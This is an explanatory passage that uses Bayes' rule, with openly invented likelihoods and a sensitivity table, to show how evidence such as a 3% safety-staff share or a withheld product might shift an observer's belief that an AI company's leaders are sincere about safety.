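Suppose an observer thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and then learns that 3% of its staff work on safety. Suppose also that 40 of every 100 companies with sincere leaders would have a share like that, and 60 of every 100 with insincere leaders. Out of 200 companies, half of them with sincere leaders, 100 would have such a share, and 40 of those 100 would have sincere leaders. The observer should therefore lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to 40%.

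Suppose the observer starts again at 50% and learns only that the company has withheld a finished product because of its dangers. If 30 of every 100 sincere companies would do this, and 5 of every 100 insincere ones, then 30 of every 35 companies that withhold a product are sincere, so the probability that this company is sincere rises to about 86%.

All these numbers are invented, and people who disagree about the companies will mostly disagree about what the numbers should be. The table shows how changing them affects the answer, starting from 50% each time.

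| Evidence and view of it | Likelihood if sincere | Likelihood if insincere | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3% safety share** | | | |
| The example above | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Hardly any believer would spend so little | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Believers often have good reasons to spend little | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Pretenders would usually spend even less | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
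| **Withheld product** | | | |
| The example above | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Fear of lawsuits would often stop pretenders too | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Pretenders would do it just as often, for publicity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |

Both sides can therefore cite the same 3% as evidence. Critics compare it with the third that Bengio and Hinton asked for, while defenders compare it with the nearly empty safety department they would expect at a company that didn't care.

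The 0.05 in the withheld-product example needs the most care, because doubling it to 0.10 lowers the result from 86% to 75%, and there are too few frontier developers to estimate it from experience. Never having withheld a product is weaker evidence than having withheld one. It lowers the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to 42%, because most sincere companies in the example wouldn't have withheld a product either.

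An observer who learns both facts about the same company can multiply the likelihoods, provided the facts are independent once we know whether the leaders are sincere. That gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if the leaders are sincere and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 if they aren't, or an 80% probability that they are sincere. If fear of lawsuits raises the 0.05 to 0.2, the two products are equal and the observer is back at 50%. But the facts may not be independent. A company short of chips might withhold a model because it couldn't serve customers, and keep its safety team small because a larger one would have no chips to use.
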